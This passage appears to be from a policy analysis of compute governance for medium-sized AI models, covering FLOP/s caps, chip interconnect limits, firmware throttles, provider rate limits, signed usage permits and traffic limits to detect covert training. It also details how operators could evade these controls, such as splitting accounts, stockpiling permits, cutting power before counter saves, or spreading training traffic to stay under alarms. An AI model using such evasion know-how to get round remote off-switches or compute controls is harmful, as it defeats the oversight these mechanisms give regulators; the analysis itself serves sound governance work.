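The 10^20 FLOP/s limit would restrain very few operators of medium-sized models. MIRI estimates that a developer needs about 1,300 H100s to finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in three months. The developer would need about 77 times as many to reach 10^20 FLOP/s afterwards, but could reach 10^18 FLOP/s on the chips it had used for training.

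Neither limit would slow down a single copy. A copy with 100 billion active weights that wrote 1,000 tokens per second would use 2×10^14 FLOP/s, two millionths of Aguirre's cap. At that speed, a copy would need 5×10^16 active weights to reach the cap. Such a high cap fits Aguirre's purpose, which is to prevent runaway superintelligence, including systems that form aggregates far larger than any group of people, but it gives a regulator little help with a medium-sized model.

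The 10^18 limit would also restrict popular services before it restricted attackers. A popular service reaches it with half a million simultaneous users. An attacker whose model was good enough to finish The Last Ones could attempt 14,400 attacks of that size every day without exceeding it. Holding the attacker to about three a day would require the limit in the table's last row, which is a fifth of one H100's peak speed. That limit would have to apply inside the chip or in the program that runs the model, because no rule about the size of clusters can enforce it.

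### Limiting which chips may connect

A regulator could limit the speed of a connected system by limiting how many chips it contains. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a group of authorised chips that communicate with each other at full speed but can exchange very little data with anything else. In *Keep the Future Human*, each chip would hold a list of the chips it may connect to, or each pair of chips would need the governor's explicit permission to connect. A list of 1,000 H100s would limit the group to about 10^18 FLOP/s.

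*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests encrypting all the traffic that leaves a chip. The authority would then control the size of each group of chips by deciding which chips receive the decryption keys. Manufacturers may add the necessary hardware anyway, because confidential computing across several chips probably requires it. The chips would also have to check for unauthorised changes to their connections and stop working if they find any.

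Most of these proposals aim at large training runs, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* expects only modest near-term benefits from them even for those runs. The proposals are less suited to inference because copies of a model can cooperate by exchanging text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses dividing chips into "pods", with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The slow connections must still let tokens pass in and out quickly, or the pod could not serve users.

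Sending text between pods takes very little network capacity. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 18 bits, so a pod that generated 5 million tokens per second would send about 90 megabits per second, which a home broadband connection can carry. Copies of a model in a hundred pods could therefore process each other's output and act as a single system a hundred times larger than the limit.

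Limits on connections between chips restrict how large a model can be run quickly, since a pod has to hold the whole model to do so. They may also restrict the speed of each copy, because spreading a model over more chips can shorten the time each token takes. But a pod would have to be very small to exclude medium-sized models. A single server with eight B200s can hold all of DeepSeek-V3, and two H100s can hold a model with 100 billion weights at one byte each.

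For the same reason, small clusters are difficult to exempt. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a cluster could run under basic rules if it were too small to do anything highly dangerous, or so small that a malicious user could easily find the same number of uncontrolled chips. The chips would first confirm that the cluster's outgoing bandwidth was too low for it to join a larger one. If the exemption covered a server with eight chips, many of the models in the middle band could run under it.

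### Slowing the chip itself

A throttle inside the chip would count operations during each short interval and make the chip wait once it reached its limit. The closest firmware proposal is *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), in which a chip stops working unless it has an up-to-date licence from a regulator. The design could work on existing chips within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. Such a licence only turns a chip on or off, whereas a speed limit also needs a reliable counter and clock.

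To limit a whole system, the authority would have to divide the permitted speed among the system's chips. An operator who connected 200,000 H100s under a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s could run each at only half speed. If the operator registered them as two systems of 100,000, none would have to slow down. The throttle therefore depends on a register that correctly records which chips work together.

The length of the averaging interval also matters. If the chips enforced a limit of 10^18 FLOP/s as a daily average, a cluster capable of 10^20 FLOP/s could use the day's allowance in about 14 minutes. A one-second average would prevent such bursts, but it would also slow a service whenever many users sent requests at once.

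A chip counts arithmetic operations and cannot directly measure how many tokens one copy of a model writes, so a limit on the speed of one copy would have to be part of the program that receives the decryption key. The program could wait between tokens, and the key server would refuse the key to any version without the delay. The issuer could set the limit as low as it liked, even for a model that runs on two chips.

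### Quotas that commercial providers publish

AI companies already limit how fast customers may use the models they host. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets separate limits on requests, tokens the model reads and tokens it writes. The table's limits for the OpenAI model come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for the model.

| Model | Lowest standard tier, tokens per minute | Highest standard tier, tokens per minute |
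|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 2 million read, 400,000 written | 10 million read, 2 million written |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5 together (Anthropic) | 500,000 read, 100,000 written | 4 million read, 800,000 written |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1 million | 40 million |

The figures understate what some customers can process. Anthropic doesn't count text stored from an earlier request towards the limit, so a customer who reuses 80 per cent of its input can process five times the stated amount. Customers can also negotiate limits above the standard tiers.

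Google applies limits to each project, and customers can see the figures for each model in their accounts. It also publishes spending limits, which range from $10 to $200 in any ten minutes for the paying customers they apply to.

These companies set quotas mainly to run their services well. OpenAI's *Rate limits* gives three reasons: preventing abuse, giving customers fair access and managing the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone who floods the service with requests to overload it. Anthropic also mentions misuse, and starts some new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud. But customers generally get higher limits by using and paying for more. At OpenAI, a customer qualifies for the highest general tier after paying $1,000. Anthropic customers can ask for an increase once they use at least half their current limit, according to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude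 API*.

Quotas also change with commercial conditions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded that OpenAI had raised the GPT-5 limit for customers on its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens per minute. *Beyond Training*, using documents from May 2026, put the limit for Anthropic's lowest tier at 30,000 input tokens per minute. Anthropic has since reorganised its tiers, and the lowest standard one now allows 2 million for most models.

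Commercial quotas are generous compared with the limits in the previous table. If GPT-6 Astra had 100 billion active weights (OpenAI does not publish the number), processing its quota of 40 million tokens per minute would take about 1.3×10^17 FLOP/s, or about 130 H100s at peak speed. The quota would also cover more than one 30-million-token task every minute. Spending limits can be stricter. At $10 per million input tokens, a customer using the full quota would reach $200,000, the highest monthly limit OpenAI lists for its general tiers, in a little over eight hours.

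Two features of commercial quotas would be useful to a regulator. Anthropic refills each allowance continuously and may enforce 60 requests per minute as one per second, which prevents a customer from using a long period's allowance at once. OpenAI also limits growth in traffic, which should be no more than 50 per cent every 15 minutes once a customer reaches 1 million input tokens per minute. Growing from 1 million to 40 million would therefore take a little over two hours, during which staff could investigate an unexpected surge.

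*Beyond Training* classifies rate limiting as currently deployable because a regulator could change quotas without new infrastructure. But a provider that enforces quotas on its customers can exempt its own staff and research.

### What counts as one system

Limits on connected systems require a clear definition of where each system ends, and nobody has agreed on one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) leaves open which chips should count as AI chips, which clusters of uncontrolled chips to prohibit, and which data centres must register. The answers depend on what the agreement is meant to prevent.

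Physical connections are the easiest boundary to inspect, because an inspector can follow cables in a building. Aguirre uses them for his rule on permission. Checking from a distance is harder, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as unsolved the problem of proving which chips belong to the same cluster. A boundary based on physical connections also misses copies that cooperate by sending text over slow connections.

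Another way to set the boundary is with the compute causal graph, which would place two copies in one system if the output of one could change the output of the other. This would catch cooperation at any distance, but the chips would have to record every exchange. The boundary could also be far too broad because the graph includes doubtful connections. Millions of office assistants that read each other's emails might count as one system unless people had significantly changed the text in between.

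Combining a limit on each physical cluster with a limit on each operator's total would avoid most of this problem. An operator who cut the fast connections between two clusters would gain nothing, because the total would still include both. The regulator would then have to decide who the operator is, a familiar legal question about companies and their subsidiaries. Different owners could still get around the limits by cooperating.

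### Splitting work among accounts and sites

A customer can try to multiply a quota by opening several accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore apply limits to a whole organisation, so an extra employee account adds no capacity. But the rules can differ by sales channel. According to AWS's *Rate limits and quotas*, customers who buy Claude through Amazon's cloud service start on the lowest tier, where limits apply to each workspace. On that wording, a customer with five workspaces would have five allowances.

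The usual response is to verify customers' identities and count all of a customer's accounts together. This works against a company that wants to keep its legal name, but less well against criminals with stolen identities or someone who buys from several providers that don't share records. *Beyond Training* describes rate limiting as only a partial defence when the operator of the service is itself a state-level adversary, though 17 of the 20 mechanisms it surveys are rated lower in that case.

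An operator with its own chips can divide work among sites instead. *Beyond Training* warns that many small deployments may together use as much computation as one large one, although none is big enough to attract attention. Decentralised networks divide even a single request among computers with different owners.

A speed limit built into the chip prevents operators from evading controls by splitting their work better than a quota on accounts does. A chip limited to half speed does the same amount of work whether it serves one account or a hundred, and it stays at half speed when its owner moves it to another building. To get more computation, the operator has to acquire more approved chips, which a register of owners would show. However, the limit on each chip must be low enough to restrict it even in a small cluster, or operators could avoid the restriction by dividing a large cluster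 into small ones.

### Faster algorithms and cheaper chips

Better algorithms let a system do more with each operation, so a fixed limit restricts less over time. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, in five years a system running at 10^18 FLOP/s could do what takes about 10^20 FLOP/s today. *Beyond Training* gives a slightly faster rate for training, a factor of about three a year on the most demanding tests.

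Aguirre replies that the international agency could lower the limit. But cheaper hardware makes a lower limit harder to enforce. Keep the Future Human also reports that the cost of a given amount of computing performance has fallen by about 30 per cent a year. On that trend, 10^18 FLOP/s, which takes $5 million worth of B200s today, would cost about $840,000 in five years. If the agency had by then also lowered the limit a hundredfold to keep up with improvements in algorithms, about $8,400 worth of hardware would reach it.

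At that price, a regulator would have to deal with small offices and enthusiasts. Aguirre accepts that the amount of hardware needed could become "uncomfortably small", and that compute might eventually stop being a useful basis for rules, but argues that the limits would still provide more time. This is a fair defence of a temporary measure against superintelligence. It is weaker for medium-sized models, which already run on few chips and would be the first to fit on hardware that is impractical to register.

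The issuer could set limits in tokens instead of FLOP/s, so that a more efficient model would not be allowed more tokens on the same chips. But a better model may also accomplish more with each token, so the issuer would still need to test new models and revise their limits.

### Legitimate uses that need speed or volume

Prices are a rough guide to how many legitimate users need speed. OpenAI charges half the normal price for work that can wait in a queue and twice the normal price for its fast mode, so some customers pay four times as much as others to get the same tokens sooner. Fast mode is up to 2.5 times the normal speed, according to LiteLLM, a software product that connects programs to many AI models. Spoken conversation, live translation and programming assistants become less useful when a model responds slowly.

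Other work involves a lot of text but can wait. A hospital sorting ten years of records can let the job run overnight. OpenAI lets customers on the highest tier queue up to 15 billion tokens of GPT-6 Astra work at a time. A limit on the speed of each copy would hardly delay such jobs, because many slow copies could share them, but a limit on the operator's total output would. The issuer could therefore reduce the harm to legitimate users by choosing the limit that addresses each model's danger, instead of applying every limit to every model.

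Petrie and colleagues would exempt workloads that authorities sign in advance, so that chips could run them even in clusters too large for other work. They also warn against irrevocable approvals, because people may discover how to misuse a model long after its release. Exemptions that expired would avoid this problem, though a business that relied on one could have its model slowed at short notice.

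Exemptions work best when the permitted job is narrow, such as transcribing speech. Computer security is the hardest case because a company that searches its own software for flaws needs the same models, the same tools and as many tokens as an attacker. If the limit is low enough to hold attackers to a few attempts a day, defenders need an exemption, and the issuer has to decide which applicants are defenders.

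## Permits that meter how much a model may be run

A speed limit restricts how much a model can do in a second or a day, but an operator that stays under it can keep running the model for years. A permit limits the total amount the model can be run, and the issuer can shut the model down by not signing another permit.

In this subject, "token" can mean either a unit of text, which a program can count, or a signed digital permission. The two are easy to confuse because a permission might allow a model to write a million text tokens. Calling the permission a "permit" avoids the confusion.

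### From the request to the last clock cycle

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed protocol for offline licensing, in which a chip can check a permit without a network connection. The chip must load only signed firmware, and that firmware contains the issuer's public key. A permit then goes through seven steps:

1. The operator collects the ID numbers of its chips and sends them to the issuer, by email or through a website. The issuer can also ask who owns the chips, where they are and what they are for.
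2. If the issuer approves, it prepares a small file for each chip. The file contains the chip's ID, a serial number and an allowance, measured in clock cycles (the regular ticks that pace a chip's work). The issuer signs the file with its private key.
3. The operator loads the file onto the chip. Ideally the chip can store several permits, so that it doesn't have to stop between them.
4. When the chip starts up, or when its last allowance runs out, it checks a stored permit. The signature must match the issuer's public key, and the ID must be the chip's own. The serial number must be higher than that of any permit the chip has used before, and the allowance must be a sensible number.
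5. The chip records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a counter.
6. The chip works normally while the counter falls with every clock cycle.
7. When the counter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another permit. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more calculations until the operator supplies one.

The permit in Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use them up in just under a week.

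To renew, the operator repeats the first three steps, and software can handle most of this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that approval could be automatic in normal times. The issuer would refuse if, for example, the chip had been moved to a prohibited country or been linked to a banned organisation. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent in which customers buy licences that unlock functions of Intel's server processors.

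Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could build a proof of concept in about three months and a sturdier version in six. Two years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed hardware-enforced permits among the mechanisms with no working prototype.

### Copied, reused and forged permits

A permit is an ordinary file, so anybody can copy it. But a chip rejects a permit issued for another chip, because the IDs don't match, and rejects a permit it has already loaded, because the serial number is no longer high enough. Nobody can write a new permit without the issuer's private key.

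The defence against reuse depends on the chip's memory. An attacker could copy the memory, use a permit, and then restore the copy so that the chip would accept the permit again. Signing the record of used permits would not prevent this, because the older record also has a valid signature. Petrie therefore suggests recording permits in fuses, which can't be repaired once the chip burns them. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and burned one per permit, each permit would have to last at least 18 days for the fuses to last five years.

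A chip without suitable memory can generate a random number each time it starts and request a permit that is valid only for that number. An old permit will then almost never work, because the number will have changed. Petrie uses this method in his later design for off-switches spread across a chip. His numbers are 128 bits long, so even after 36 trillion permits the chance that a new number matches an old one is about 1 in 10^25. However, the chip loses any remaining allowance when the power goes off, so it needs a new permit from the issuer at every restart.

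Both methods work in an air-gapped data centre, which has no connection to outside networks. With serial numbers, the issuer can sign several permits in advance and the operator can carry them into the building on a storage device. With random numbers, somebody must first carry the numbers out, about 10 kilobytes of data by Petrie's estimate. He acknowledges that operators who isolate their machines to prevent leaks may object to any new outgoing channel.

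### What the counter should count

Petrie metered clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he only wanted to switch chips on or off. *Keep the Future Human* suggests licensing inference by time, FLOP or possibly text tokens. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* adds memory traffic, chip-to-chip traffic and energy as options, and leaves the choice as an open research question. All of these measures can overstate or understate how much work a model has done.

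| Quantity | How it can mismeasure inference |
|---|---|
| Time or clock cycles | Counts waiting as work, so an operator with busier chips gets more text from the same permit |
| FLOP | Allows ten times as much text from a model with a tenth of the active weights |
| Text tokens | Counts a text token from a weak model the same as one from a strong model |
| Memory traffic | Counts less per text token when the chip serves many users at once |
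| Chip-to-chip traffic | Counts almost nothing if each copy of the model fits on one chip |
| Energy | Includes power that an idle chip draws, and allows more work on more efficient chips |

Clock cycles are a better measure of training than of inference because a chip spends less time waiting for memory during training. An operator that reaches 40 per cent of peak speed gets four times as much computation out of each cycle as one that reaches 10 per cent.

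Memory traffic has a worse flaw, which is that metering it favors users who run many conversations at once. To write one token with a model that has 100 billion active weights, stored at one byte each, chips have to read 100 gigabytes from memory. If they write the next token for 50 users at the same time, they can read the weights once for all of them, and the traffic falls to about 2 gigabytes per token. (This leaves out the memory that each user's earlier text takes up.) The same permit would then cover up to 50 times as much text for a fraud operation running many conversations at once as for a person with a single conversation, even though permits are meant above all to limit that kind of mass use.

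Chip-to-chip traffic is also a poor measure of how much a model is run, because a thousand copies of a small model, each on its own chip, exchange no data. Energy use is harder to fake if several sensors measure it, but the permit issuer would need to set a different allowance for each generation of chips.

Text tokens are the closest of the six quantities to what people care about, such as how many messages a model has written. The chip's own counters cannot measure tokens, so the program that runs the model has to count them. FLOP is the best quantity a chip can count by itself, but the issuer has to know the model's size to convert FLOP into an amount of text.

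A permit could combine several counts. Petrie proposes that the chip compare these counts and discard its remaining allowance if they disagree, which would make tampering with a single counter pointless. Owners can reset the counters on existing chips, so permits would need more secure counters.

A counter must also keep its value when the power is cut. Ordinary permanent memory is too slow to update with every operation and wears out if written to too often. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests saving the count at intervals, such as once an hour, and including a small store of electricity so the chip can save the final value when the power fails. Without that store, an owner could cut the power just before each hourly save and get almost an hour of unmetered use every time. In Petrie's firmware design, the owner has no reason to try this because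 the chip discards the rest of a permit when it loses power.

### An hour, a day or a month

Suppose an operator has 1,000 H100s that each run at 40 per cent of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s. Together they perform 4×10^17 FLOP/s, or about 3.5×10^22 FLOP a day. That is enough for a model with 100 billion active weights to process about 1.7×10^11 text tokens a day.

The length of a permit determines how much operators can still do after the issuer decides to stop them, and how badly they suffer if the issuer's servers fail. The table assumes a six-hour server failure, permits that expire at evenly spaced times, and that each chip requests a new permit only when its old one expires. Each task in the table is the size of AISI's simulated network attack.

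| Permit length | Text tokens possible after a refusal, at most | Tasks of 30 million text tokens | Chips that stop in a six-hour failure | Chip-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7.2×10^9 | 240 | 1,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 day | 1.7×10^11 | 5,760 | 250 | 750 |
| 30 days | 5.2×10^12 | 172,800 | 8 | 25 |

Even an hourly permit leaves time for 240 attacks of that size, so no practical permit length can prevent an individual attack. Permit length matters a great deal against a long campaign, because the operator can do 720 times as much with the rest of a monthly permit as with the rest of an hourly one.

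The table understates the damage from a server failure if a model is spread over several chips, because the whole group stops when one of them does. Operators could avoid this extra damage by having the permits of each group end together. They could also renew early. If an operator always renewed daily permits with 12 hours left, a six-hour failure would not stop any chips. Hourly permits are too short for early renewal to cover such a failure.

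When an operator renews a permit early, the new allowance should replace the old one instead of adding to it. In step 5 of Petrie's protocol, the chip adds the new allowance to its counter. An operator who renewed halfway through a daily permit would then have a day and a half of use left, and a refusal to renew again would take effect half a day later.

The proposals recommend different lengths because they address different failures. Keep the Future Human favours granting permission in small amounts, so that the issuer has to renew it almost continuously and can turn the model off quickly. Petrie's off-switch paper recommends permits that last long enough, for example days, for engineers to restore a broken connection. In an emergency, operators could send requests by satellite or carry them on storage devices. For a medium-sized model that could do harm through the volume of its work,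 a daily permit with early renewal seems a fair compromise. The model can keep running through a failure of up to 12 hours, and after a refusal the operator can do at most one more day's work.

Long permits don't help after a power cut if the allowance returns to zero at every restart. If the operator's data centre lost power while the issuer's servers were down, all 1,000 chips would stay off, whether their permits had been for an hour or a month. Under the firmware protocol, chips could restart with another stored permit, but they would lose the rest of the one in use, and they would lose more if that permit was longer.

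Shorter permits also mean more work for the issuer. A million chips with hourly permits would need about 280 signatures a second. For his off-switches, Petrie assumes 1,000 security blocks on each chip and two permits per block per day, which comes to about 23,000 signatures a second for a million chips.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

A chip doesn't have to stop completely when its permit runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes throttles that would slow the whole chip or restrict one function, such as memory transfers. A throttle would help a hospital whose permit renewal was late. But if the 1,000 chips in the example slowed to a tenth of their normal speed, they could still process 17 billion text tokens a day, enough for more than 500 large tasks.

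A chip cannot distinguish a refusal from a server failure, because no permit arrives in either case. A throttle mild enough to let an innocent operator keep working during a failure also lets a dangerous one keep working after a refusal. The issuer could limit this by letting the chip run slowly for a few days and then halting it.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a harsher response, in which a chip can disable itself when its licence expires. This would suit stolen chips, but if the damage were permanent, a long failure of the licensing server could also destroy the chips of operators who had done nothing wrong.

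### Permits for a chip, an operator or a named model

A permit for a chip is the simplest kind, because the chip only has to check its own ID and count its own work. Petrie expects this to be easier than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish between types of workload. But a permit for a chip covers any model its owner loads, so when the issuer refuses to renew it, the owner's harmless work stops too.

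A permit for an operator would give the company one allowance to share among all its chips. Chips without a network connection cannot track how much the others have used. If the operator in the example received a single permit for a day's work, 3.5×10^22 FLOP, and copied it to all 1,000 chips, each chip could use the whole amount, and at their usual speed they could all run for 1,000 days. The issuer therefore has to divide the allowance into a separate permit for each chip, or the operator needs a trusted server that releases it in small amounts and keeps a running total. Separate permits work offline, but when a chip breaks down, the other chips cannot use what remains of its allowance.

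A permit for a specific model would let the issuer stop one dangerous system without affecting anything else on the same chips. This requires the chip to identify which model it is running. A counter of clock cycles or FLOP can't do that, because it counts down the same way for a medical transcription model as for one that attacks computer networks. Petrie's off-switch paper mentions permits for particular weights or workloads only as future work.

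If the weights are encrypted, the approved program that receives the decryption key can refuse to start the model without a valid permit for it. The program can identify the model by calculating a fingerprint of the weights and comparing it with the one in the permit. Fine-tuning the model or converting it to a smaller number format would change the fingerprint and require a new permit. The system has to list allowed models rather than forbidden ones, because an operator could evade a list of forbidden fingerprints by altering one weight and running almost the same model.

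Requiring a permit for "running a large model" in general is harder still. If the operator spread the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek-V3 over eight chips, each would hold about 84 billion. A chip with access only to its own memory could register this share as a complete, much smaller model. The chips would have to add up their shares, or the operator would have to declare the model's size. If the operator declared a small model and ran a large one, a FLOP counter would show nothing unusual, even though a more capable model was producing the text.

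### Operating licences in the flexHEG design

Petrie and colleagues call their permit an operating licence. A chip with a guarantee processor could require one for particular actions, such as very large training runs. The developer would receive the licence after passing an audit. An authority could also approve a single run by signing it. Or the chip could require a licence for any use, which would make the licence a remote off-switch.

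They distinguish licences from the other rules that a guarantee processor enforces. Those other rules would normally be the same for everybody, and the chip can apply them by checking the work it is given. A licence lets an authority act against one operator because of something the chip cannot detect, such as a fraud that customers reported to the police. The same discretion would let the authority treat an operator unfairly.

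An operator can prove that it received a licence by showing the licence. Proving that the issuer never signed one is harder, but governments may want this proof from each other. If a government could show that it had issued no licence for a particular chip, its rivals would know that the chip was not running, even if they couldn't inspect it.

Petrie and colleagues point out that authorities could sign the most popular models as safe in advance. Most chips that serve customers could then run those models without an operating licence, and operators would need one only for general computing, mainly to develop new models. The issuer would have far fewer permits to grant, and ordinary services would keep running if its server failed. But the issuer would no longer meter the models that people use most, so this arrangement suits small, narrow models better than the medium-sized ones that the permits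 are for.

### Stockpiled permits

An operator who expects a shutdown could save permits and use them after the issuer stops signing. This is easy when permits limit how much work the chips do. If the issuer allows the 1,000 chips enough FLOP to run at peak speed for a month, and the operator runs them at 40 per cent of that speed, it will have enough left at the end of the month to continue at the same rate for another 45 days.

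Petrie suggests that the issuer should ask each chip for an attestation showing which permits it has used before signing more. Allowing only one unused permit per chip would keep the stockpile small. Random numbers also help, because the issuer cannot sign a permit until the chip has produced the number for it. But if the counter falls only when the chip does work, a chip that is switched on and idle keeps any allowance already in its counter.

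The permit therefore needs an end date as well as an amount, and the chip needs a clock that its owner cannot change. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that owners might slow such a clock by changing the temperature around it or interfering with its power supply. It suggests sensors that detect this and delete the chip's keys. The clock also needs a battery to keep running when the machine is unplugged. If firmware on existing chips enforced the permits, the issuer would probably have to rely on attestation and small allowances.

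### False declarations

An operator can also lie in its application. It might claim to transcribe medical records while it runs a fraud service, or apply through a shell company. Attestation would not expose either lie, so people have to check the application. Petrie recommends unannounced inspections to confirm that chips are where their owners claim. If inspectors find chips missing, the issuer can refuse permits for them.

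Renewal makes lying harder to sustain. A person who buys a smuggled chip must keep deceiving the issuer for as long as the chip is in use. If an owner sells a chip illegally and reports it lost, the buyer gets only the permits already stored on it. Shorter permits also limit how much an operator can run a model if the issuer believes a false application. For the operator in the example, a daily permit would allow 170 billion text tokens and a monthly one would allow 5.2 trillion.

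### When the issuer cannot sign

Petrie suggests that the issuer should sign the permits and that chip manufacturers, which already run servers for their customers, should distribute them. If a manufacturer's servers failed, the issuer could send the signed files to operators another way, since the files don't need to be secret, but this would not help if the signing system failed.

If an attacker destroyed every copy of the private key, no one could sign another permit, and chips with the issuer's public key built into their circuits would stop for good. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. If an attacker stole the key instead, they could sign unlimited permits. Honest owners could install firmware with a new key, but owners using the stolen key would have no reason to, and no one could replace a key built into the circuit. Petrie suggests using different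 keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch.

Requiring several signatures protects against theft, and it can make failures rarer or more common, depending on how many signatures a permit needs. If five signers' systems each work 99 per cent of the time and fail independently, operators can get a permit about 95 per cent of the time when all five must sign, and about 99.999 per cent of the time when any three are enough. Keep the Future Human allows for this kind of arrangement, and Petrie's firmware paper suggests requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators. The signers' systems would have to be separate, because a flaw in shared software could stop them all at once.

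## Checking that inference chips are not used for training

An operator can use a permit measured in FLOP for either training or inference, because a chip's counter counts all arithmetic the same way. The operator in the earlier example, with 1,000 H100s, could apply for permits to serve customers, train a new model instead, and reach the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The new model would be unencrypted, so the operator could run it on other chips without permits or speed limits.

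A guarantee processor that accepted only approved programs would prevent inference chips from being used for training, but so far it exists only as a design. The methods in this section use network equipment, power meters and readings that existing chips provide. They all rely on differences between training and inference.

### How training differs from inference

When developers train a model on many chips, they usually run several copies of it on different data. After each step, the copies exchange gradients, which are lists of adjustments to the weights, before they continue. Copies that serve customers don't need to do this. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much data each use would transfer for DeepSeek-R1. Its gradients take up 1.34 terabytes, so at one step every ten seconds, a group of chips training the model would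 send and receive roughly 10^11 bytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving customers would need only about 10^6 bytes per second, because a text token takes about two bytes.

Training also needs more memory. Running a model in an 8-bit format takes one byte per weight, plus space for users' text. Training takes 8 to 16 bytes per weight, according to *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, in which the company Lucid Computing proposes a way to prevent secret training. DeepSeek-V3 would therefore need about 0.7 TB to run and 5.4 to 10.7 TB to train.

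A large training run lasts weeks or months, and each step starts from weights that the previous step changed. An inference request is much shorter and does not change the weights, so an inspector with the same weights, input and random numbers can repeat one reply without repeating any others. The inspector would need everything the earlier steps had left in memory to repeat one training step.

### Limits on traffic between racks

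A rack is a cabinet of servers that share fast connections. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Joshua Clymer suggests disconnecting the fast cables between racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes per second. Simple devices would then limit each rack to 100 kilobytes per second (kB/s) in each direction. He thinks governments could do both securely with a year's notice.

Clymer derives this limit from Google's traffic. In late 2025, Google had roughly 3 million H100 equivalents and processed 480 trillion text tokens a month. With 100 H100 equivalents per rack, it would have 30,000 racks, each processing 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,200 per second. Clymer writes 12 billion per second, which must be an error, since his estimate of 20 kB/s matches 6,200 tokens per second at about three bytes per token. The limit is therefore five times the average traffic.

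Busy racks need more capacity than the average. Lucid Computing estimates that a fully used rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips could read 450,000 tokens per second, or about 1,800 kB/s of plain text. Clymer's limit would cut that to about an eighteenth. Images need still more capacity, so Lucid proposes a limit 1,250 times Clymer's. The last column of the table shows how long it would take to send DeepSeek-R1's gradients once.

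| Source | Limit in each direction | Group of chips | Time to send 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer | 100 kB/s | Rack of about 100 H100 equivalents | 155 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) | Server with two A100s | 16 days |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | Rack of 72 GB200s | 3 hours |

Even three hours would make ordinary training about 1,000 times slower, if a step normally takes ten seconds.

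Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on two servers with two older A100 chips each. Training produced 2,000 to 3,000 MB/s of traffic between the servers, while text inference produced about 0.01 MB/s. Generating images came closest to their limit, at up to 0.7 MB/s. Loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for approved weights.

An engineering team could deploy their monitoring software in only a few person-weeks. But it runs on the operator's own machines, and they say it is trivial to spoof. A separate device on the cable would be harder to fake. They report that the company Amodo has built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to enforce limits.

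### Traffic shaping with random routing

Lucid Computing would add a second obstacle by dividing machines into "pods", each with just enough memory and network capacity to serve the largest permitted model. A router would send each request to a random pod, and pods could not contact each other directly. In Lucid's example, each pod is a rack of 72 GB200s that serves a model with 6 trillion weights, and a cheater tries to train one with 60 trillion.

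Lucid's formula for the cheater's slowdown works as follows:

- Training the larger model takes at least 480 TB of memory, and a rack has 30.5 TB. The cheater has to divide the model into at least 16 stages on different racks.
- For each text token, data crosses 15 boundaries between stages on the way forward and 15 on the way back. At about 33 kilobytes per crossing, that makes nearly 1 megabyte per token.
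- Only one rack in 16 holds the stage that needs the data. With random routing, the cheater has to send everything 16 times on average, or about 16 megabytes per token.
- At 125 MB/s, each rack can train on about 8 tokens per second instead of 12,000.

Training is then about 1,500 times slower, or about 370 times slower if the cheater compresses the data to a quarter of its size. Even with compression, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10,000 racks about four years. But if the operator could choose which racks share a router, it could group the racks for each stage together and reduce the slowdown to as little as 25 times. Lucid therefore proposes that auditors assign the racks at random and reshuffle them regularly.

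These figures come from an appendix that Lucid produced with an AI research tool. The company was still working on a first implementation when it published the design, and nobody had yet tried to defeat it. Honest operators would have to move web searches and code execution outside the pods, use other machines for debugging and fine-tuning, and include the whole conversation so far in each request.

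Lucid acknowledges that the design does not cover models small enough to train inside one pod. These include most medium-sized models. DeepSeek-V3's training would fit in the 13.5 TB of fast memory in Lucid's example rack. At the training speed Lucid assumes, one rack would perform 10^24 FLOP in 40 days, DeepSeek-V3's 3×10^24 in four months and 10^25 in 13 months, with no traffic leaving the rack. A single rack could therefore carry out training runs across the whole of the MIRI draft's band.

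Smaller pods would help somewhat. A server with eight B200s can run DeepSeek-V3 but has only about a quarter of the memory needed to train it. It could still train a smaller model, though more slowly.

### Training over slow connections

Developers have also found ways to train with much less communication. In DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and then the groups average their changes. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this with an exchange every 500 steps, total traffic between their servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The exchanges came in bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, so an alarm set at 1 MB/s still detected them.

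A more careful operator would spread the bursts out. The experiment's other alarm goes off at 2 gigabytes in an hour, so sending the same 100 gigabytes over 50 hours would trigger neither alarm. Training would be slower, but the traffic would look normal to the inspector.

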